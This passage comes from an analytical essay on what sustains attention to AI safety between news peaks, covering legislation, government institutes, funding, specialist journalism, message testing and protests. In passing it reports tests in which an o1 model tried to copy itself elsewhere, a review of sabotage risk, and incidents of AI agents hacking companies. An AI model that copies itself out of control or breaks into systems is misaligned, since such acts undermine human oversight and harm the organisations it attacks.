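| Sanders and Casar's bill | September 2026 | Alarm | Not law |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Alarm | No |
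| Three frontier AI proposals | Before Congress on 4 December 2026 | No count since September | Not law |

Whether a law looks like a response to the news can depend on which of its dates is compared with coverage. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when public concern about extinction was rising again, but Governor Hochul signed it in December, when talk of an AI bubble was common. Companies don't have to comply until 2027. The European rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5 came out, but the Commission had proposed the law in 2021. The date of introduction is probably the best one to compare with coverage, since that is when a sponsor decided the subject merited legislation.

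### Counting the talk

A larger dataset would help, and the obvious candidate is Stanford HAI's AI Index. The 2025 edition counts mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries and territories. These rose by 21.3 percent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and had grown more than ninefold since 2016. The 2026 edition drops this count and instead counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI.

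| Year | Legislative sessions mentioning AI | Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | State AI laws passed | US federal AI regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 18 | – | – |
| 2023 | 1,557 | 131 | 49 | 25 |
| 2024 | 1,889 | – | 131 | 59 |
| 2025 | – | 102 | 150 | 58 |

These figures measure interest in AI generally, not just in AI safety. The researchers searched for the words "artificial intelligence" and counted each legislative session once, however often the words came up. A session in which one member praises AI for helping farmers therefore counts the same as a full day's debate on human extinction from AI. Spain supplied 314 of the 1,889 sessions in 2024, about one in six, so the habits of one parliament can noticeably change the world total.

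The number of congressional witnesses follows the boom more closely. It rose sevenfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and was 22 percent lower in 2025. That fits the finding that hearings respond to news, although the 2026 edition doesn't include the 2024 figure. The edition sorts the witnesses into 12 subject areas, from energy to national security, none of which is catastrophe or loss of control. Industry's share of the witnesses grew from 13 percent in the 2017–2018 Congress to 37 percent in the current one, so the increase in AI hearings has brought much more testimony from companies that sell AI.

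The number of AI regulations doesn't measure the direction of policy. It went from 59 in 2024 to 58 in 2025, while the federal government reversed its approach. Trump's order replacing Biden's counts as an AI regulation, as Biden's did.

Laws are rarer than any of this activity suggests. In 2024 members of Congress proposed 221 bills related to AI and passed four.

### News, calendars or elections?

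The record fits the idea that peaks in coverage bring hearings and pledges, while laws come later. Companies made promises at the White House 52 days after the extinction statement in 2023, and again 21 days after Coxon's post in 2026. But the Seoul pledges came in a quieter month, and the idea doesn't specify how much later laws should come. Newsom signed SB 53 about 28 months after the extinction statement. Any law that passes between two peaks comes after one of them, so the idea is testable only if its supporters name a lag in advance. With a two-year lag, for example, new laws prompted by the September alarm would pass in the autumn of 2028.

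Legislative calendars explain the exact dates much better than coverage does. Newsom's veto and his signature both fell on 29 September because California's legislature finishes in late August or mid-September and the governor then has about a month to decide. Persistent sponsors matter too, since Wiener introduced a second bill after Newsom vetoed the first. But calendars don't explain why Wiener chose AI at all. He introduced SB 1047 less than nine months after the extinction statement, and the alarm may well have encouraged him. If so, coverage would have mattered when the bill was being drafted, long before any law passed.

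Elections offer the clearest single example of what moves governments to act. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025, as his party had told voters he would, and nothing in that month's news explains the decision. SuperSummary reports that Kingdon also considered changes of administration powerful because they replace the people in charge. Britain's Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion of its predecessor's technology and AI projects within a month of taking office in 2024, though that money was for computing power rather than safety, and the new ministers said the Conservatives had never properly funded the projects.

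But elections can't explain why a politician changes course in office. Newsom rejected one safety bill and signed another a year later, during a slump in excitement about AI. He seems to have changed course because the second bill was better drafted. Trump spent 2025 removing rules for AI developers, then in September 2026 signed an accord that asks them to hire auditors, when alarm about AI was at its highest so far. News coverage and that summer's hacking incidents are both plausible reasons for his shift, and nothing published so far separates their effects.

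Party control may matter more than any particular election. Democratic governors signed all three state safety laws. Texas, under a Republican governor, also passed an AI law in 2025, but Stanford HAI notes that legislators had already removed most of its duties for private companies.

Two peaks and three state laws are too few to rule out coincidence. If the peaks are taken to be January to November 2023 and September to November 2026, they cover 14 of the 47 months from January 2023. If governors had signed the three laws in months picked at random, all three would have missed the peaks 35 percent of the time (33/47 cubed). That chance would fall below 5 percent only with at least nine laws, all signed outside the peaks. Even nine would be weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because states copy one another's bills.

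## What keeps attention on AI safety between peaks?

Gavin Newsom's expert advisers did much of their work on AI safety rules while Americans' concern about extinction from AI was at its lowest, so some people evidently kept working on the subject after the alarm of 2023. Anthony Downs thought attention settles above its old level after a peak partly because governments set up new bodies that persist. Laws, regular reports, salaries, specialist reporters, accidents and everyday grievances might similarly help sustain attention to AI safety.

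Concern about extinction fell during 2024 and stayed low until the spring of 2025, and enthusiasm for AI products dipped in the second half of 2025. Anything that holds attention on AI safety between peaks should have continued through at least one of these quiet periods.

### Institutes with budgets

Closing a government institute is harder than dropping a news subject, because a minister has to announce the closure, dismiss the staff and explain why, while an editor only has to stop commissioning articles.

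Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of what keeps attention on AI safety between peaks. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and AI companies let it test some models before release. Its parent ministry, DSIT, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, during the slump after GPT-5. By February 2026, its fund for alignment research had reached £27 million and chosen its first grantees.

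The American institute has fared less well. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of people working in the field, estimates its safety staff at 10, compared with 75 for the British institute. The difference is large, though both figures are guesses from websites and LinkedIn, and the British one is clearly too low.

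The international network that links such institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A newspaper archive search for "AI safety institute" would probably show a steep fall in mentions in 2025, even if reporters wrote about these bodies as often as before. Stanford HAI reports that more governments have set up these institutes.

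The institutes are good evidence that expert work can outlast a peak, but much weaker evidence that public attention can. In one of its July 2026 briefings, the British institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's skill at cyberattacks. MLex covered the warning in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), but MLex is a subscription service for people who follow regulation, so few voters will have seen the story.

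A permanent budget protects an institute's staff better than its original purpose, because a government can keep the institute and change what it works on. British ministers did this when they dropped bias from their institute's work.

### Deadlines set by law

A law can require companies to publish information about AI's dangers whether or not anyone is asking for it. American regulators already get a steady supply of crash reports from makers of self-driving cars this way.

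California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also requires safety frameworks that explain how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

These duties can't explain what happened in 2024 or most of 2025, because Europe's began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. The European Commission couldn't fine companies for breaking the European rules until August 2026.

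The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. According to Stanford HAI, the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40 in 2025. Changes in the questions or in the companies scored could account for some of the drop. Still, companies that disclose voluntarily may stop once pressure eases, which is why a legal duty to disclose might help.

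The new laws may produce less news than the monthly crash data on self-driving cars. California exempts AI developers' incident reports from public-records requests, and its emergency services office will publish only an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. A reporter could write one story from that summary but couldn't name the companies involved. The published frameworks do name the company, but they are long procedural documents that may have few readers outside the field.

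### Reports that come round again

Recurring publications give reporters an occasion to return to a subject. The *International AI Safety Report* has followed the timetable of international summits. Its interim version came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, before the summits in Paris and India. Two shorter updates followed in the autumn of 2025. All of these appeared between the two big waves of alarm.

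Outside reviewers also kept publishing. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 disappointed people, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

System cards are different because their timing depends on product launches. A system card describes how a developer tested a new model and what problems it found. Most come out on launch day, so they add safety material to the news when excitement about capabilities is already high, but they do little to keep attention on safety between launches.

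There are exceptions. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its system card until August. Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, included the card in its 9 August briefing. Its 6 December briefing, near the low point in public concern, covered "o1 self-exfiltration", meaning tests in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to copy itself elsewhere.

These examples show that the documents gave specialists something to write about in quiet months, but not that general newspapers covered them. A weekly count of articles mentioning the *International AI Safety Report* after each edition would show whether it makes news beyond the field or mainly gives experts a common reference.

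### Money and jobs

People whose salaries depend on AI safety have a reason to keep working on it after reporters lose interest. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Technical researchers increased from 300 to 600, and people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work increased from 100 to 500.

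Growth from 400 to roughly 1,100 over three years would be about 40 percent a year. Some of that increase exists only because the 2025 count includes more organisations than the earlier one did.

The count also can't show whether the field shrank when coverage fell, because its graphs assume that each organisation has had its present staff since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for instance, appears with 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010.

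The founding dates are more useful. Sorting the organisations on the two lists by year gives these totals:

| Year founded | Technical organisations | Non-technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025 (part of the year) | 5 | 2 |

2024 was the best year on both lists, though it should have been a poor one if founders and funders had followed public alarm closely. The non-technical total includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old research group that moved into advocacy, but removing it wouldn't change the result. The three closures on the technical list also came in 2024, and one of them was the institute's technical research.

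This is fairly good evidence that the field didn't shrink when public concern did, but the field may still depend on peaks. Raising money and hiring people takes time, so many of the 2024 organisations may exist because of the alarm of 2023. With a delay of a year or so, work would continue through a short trough but not necessarily through a long one.

Funding can also collapse for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, which ended a charitable fund that had promised large grants to AI safety groups. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month, so some of those groups lost promised funding just as the public was becoming interested in AI.

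Complete yearly figures for safety funding would be a better test than headcount, but they are hard to assemble because companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research. Businesses in general seem to have kept hiring in the related field of AI governance, where Stanford HAI reports that specialist roles grew by 17 percent in 2025. But most of those people manage ordinary business risks such as privacy.

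Very little of the field's workforce tries to reach the public. The organisations that the non-technical list labels "advocacy" have 79 full-time equivalents, about 7 percent of the total. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that grassroots groups have received far too little money compared with the rest of the field. Gates founded such a group and is clearly sympathetic to them, but the headcount supports the complaint.

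### Reporters who stay on the subject

General reporters tend to write about AI when a company gives them a reason to, as the Reuters Institute's research on British newspapers showed. In a week with no launches, a reporter who covers AI full time can still follow a bill through its committees or read a system card.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for some of this reporting. Its *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page describes a 12-month fellowship that places early-career journalists in major newsrooms. The hosts include *The Guardian*, Bloomberg, *TIME* and *The Verge*, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Bye, a 2024 fellow, recalls in *AI Journalist* that the centre chose eight people from more than 500 candidates.

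A fellow's salary lasts for the year even if readers lose interest, so this money should help most in a trough. Transformer, a Tarbell project that carries no advertising, is a good example. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, published briefings in most weeks of autumn 2024, with a four-week gap in August and another in December. Every item in the listings for those months has his byline, so continuous coverage at that time depended heavily on when he took time off.

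Tarbell planned to give out only $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025, in awards of $1,000 to $15,000, which is enough for between 23 and 350 awards. After ChatGPT came out, the 18 popular news sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied published about 840 articles on AI a month. Grants on this scale can pay for investigations that wouldn't otherwise happen, but they can't increase total coverage much. Hashim and the podcaster Daniel Filan discussed newsrooms' limited resources in *38.4* (Filan, 2025), an interview about why the press doesn't cover AI more.

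Some large outlets, including *Fortune*, also employ their own AI reporters. Article counts don't show whether these outlets kept those posts when interest dipped, but staff lists would make this easy to check.

Organisations with a strong interest in AI safety fund Transformer and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as its main funder. Coefficient Giving is also one of the largest donors to AI safety research. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists ten other funders of the centre, including the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

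Transformer promises that funders have no say in its stories and that it will disclose the connection when it writes about them. It also states its starting assumption, that AI may soon transform society and could pose large risks. This is more candid than many publications. But funders can affect coverage without interfering with individual articles, because they choose which publications to pay for. An editor who thought the danger was mostly hype would have trouble finding an equivalent grant.

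The overlap also makes the arrangement fragile. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, researchers, campaigners and the reporters who write about them could all lose funding in the same year.

### Accidents, and the groups ready to use them

Political scientists call a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most changed which issues dominated discussion among people working on related policy. They could also prompt interest groups to mobilise, some to widen the argument and others to contain it. An event's effect depended partly on who was already organised around the subject.

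Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. If no group is working on the problem, newspapers may cover the break-in for three days and stop when the hospital is running again. If a campaign already has a draft bill, a list of supporters and a spokesperson ready to go on television that evening, the break-in may lead to a hearing and more stories.

The best example from a quiet period came in late August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's release, when the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public searches for "AI regulation" had stayed close to zero until the suicide stories appeared, even after the extinction statement, the letter calling for a pause and the Bletchley summit. California's bill on companion chatbots was already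 under way when the parents sued.

The Raine lawsuit raised interest in regulation while excitement about AI was falling, but the interest was mostly in children and chatbots. Someone who searched for "AI regulation" after reading about the case may never have thought about loss of control.

When AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, an existing campaign was ready to respond. WeMove Europe's August petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), opens with an incident in which Meta's AI hacked a company, calls it the third such case in a few weeks, and asks the EU to work towards a temporary pause on dangerous systems.

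Climate, civil rights and union leaders launched the American group Irreplaceable in August, so it already existed when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. By 22 September it was collecting signatures through its page *Does This AI Researcher’s Warning Worry You?* (2026), which quotes an Anthropic researcher's fear of extinction. The page then had 122 signatures out of a target of 5,000. It may have only just started collecting them, since the ten most recent people had all signed within eight minutes.

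Readiness alone isn't enough. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew far less attention than Coxon's, although PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, was organising a march in London that month.

Such events seem to be getting more common. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of harm and near misses, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The monthly count from an OECD monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news articles, peaked at 435 in January 2026.

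Both databases rely on journalists, so they partly measure coverage. This makes them less reliable for judging how dangerous AI has become, but useful for measuring attention. If reporters had lost interest in AI's harms after GPT-5, the OECD's count should have fallen, but it peaked five months later. However, most of these incidents have nothing to do with extinction, and a change in how the software groups articles could also raise the count.

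### Jobs, children and data centres

Alarm about AI might last longer if people connect it to problems they meet every month, such as electricity bills or a shrinking number of entry-level jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper by people at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, argues for making this connection. Its central claim is that three years of prominent extinction warnings had not produced sustained public mobilisation.

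Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people pay little attention to AI safety. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

They then tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores zero.

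Jobs was the top theme, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of people, although those aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

The sample was large enough, since each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). The choice of messages is a bigger problem. Mental health scored badly largely because of one odd line about AI as a therapist, and three messages on extinction can't represent every way of describing the risk.

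The method also only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them would get people to protest. Nobody in the survey had to sign or attend anything. Even the winning theme has a drawback, because focus group participants who worried about their jobs rarely saw politics as the answer and assumed it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to build a public movement, so they have a stake in finding messages that work, but no obvious stake in messages about extinction doing badly. As background, they describe concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60 percent, and cite the Seismic Foundation among their sources. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post that agrees with their advice, cites the same foundation for a fall from 67 to 36 percent in two years. These figures can't both describe the same trend,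 and the results of YouGov's repeated question about extinction match neither, since concern in America fell and then recovered.

Some evidence suggests that people can take in an extinction warning if someone explains it at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk at Harvard. Their median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their minds most. But people who go to a talk on AI risk are already interested, and a changed estimate may not lead them to sign a petition or vote differently.

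The autumn of 2026 was a much bigger test. Coxon's warning was about extinction, and it held the news for more than two weeks, which counts strongly against the idea that people always turn away from the subject. Turnout at protests gives a less encouraging picture for campaigners:

| Protest | Main demand | People |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | Company heads to back a pause | Over 300 |
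| San Francisco, 17 September | Stop the AI race | About two dozen |
| San Francisco, 20 October (part of a 50-city walkout) | Freeze AI development | About two dozen |
| London, 21 November | Moratorium on advanced AI | About 1,000 |
| London, 5 December | Controls on AI and data centres | Hundreds |

The February figure comes from the organisers, PauseAI (2026), who called the protest the largest ever held specifically about AI. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen people nine days after Coxon's post, when coverage was near its height. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported a similar number outside OpenAI's office a month later, although other people were protesting elsewhere that day.

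London turnout more than tripled between February and November. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) and Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* both give the figure of 1,000, but they may have got it from the organisers. The growth is impressive, but the crowd was small for a warning that had 150 million views.

One comparison goes against the paper. The November rally asked for a moratorium and drew about 1,000 people. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug marched through the same city with demands that included data centres, and only hundreds came. If concrete grievances always attracted more people, the second march should have been larger. But the marches were so close together that some people will have felt one was enough, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

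Local campaigns against data centres have done much better. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares February's march, which drew 300 people and did not win a pause, with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition takes far less time than marching, so the outcomes are a better comparison than the numbers.

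Opposition to a data centre may do little for AI safety. A resident who objects to its noise and water use has won if the company builds in the next county, but the company can still train the same model there.

Campaigners have nevertheless been building alliances. In March 2026, six months before Coxon's resignation, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* brought unions, parents' groups and religious organisations together with PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes a PauseAI leader telling protesters in London, "We do not agree on everything."

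Hashim, in *AI populism's safety problem*, thinks popular anger at AI companies may be the only way to get attention for existential risk, but doubts that the coalition between safety advocates and populists is solid. In primary elections in North Carolina and California, safety advocates ended up opposing progressives who gave little weight to existential risk. Such a coalition could keep AI in the news for years while preventing extinction remained a minor part of its demands.

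### Which of these work?

The factors that keep experts working on AI safety are mostly different from those that might keep the public interested, and are better supported by evidence. The table ranks each factor by the strength of the evidence for its effect on the audience it seems to hold best.

| Candidate | Sustains expert work? | Sustains public attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Strong evidence in Britain, weaker in the US | Little sign of it |
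| Money and jobs | Fairly strong: more new organisations in 2024 than in 2023 | Little sign of it |
| Recurring publications | Moderate: they kept appearing in quiet months | Unknown |
| Specialist reporters | Moderate: Transformer kept publishing | Weak: too few to change total coverage |
| Incidents, resignations and lawsuits | Little direct evidence | Moderate: the Raine lawsuit and the September alarm |
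| Jobs, children and data centres | Little direct evidence | Moderate for AI in general, weak for extinction |
| Legal reporting duties | Too new to judge | Too new to judge |

Institutes come first because they had budgets and published work during months when interest was low. Incidents rank above grievances for public attention because the Raine lawsuit raised interest in regulation during a slump, while most of the evidence on grievances comes from surveys or from campaigns about other issues. Legal duties come last only because they have not yet gone through a period of low interest. They could move up the table quickly if companies keep filing reports in a year when few people worry about AI.
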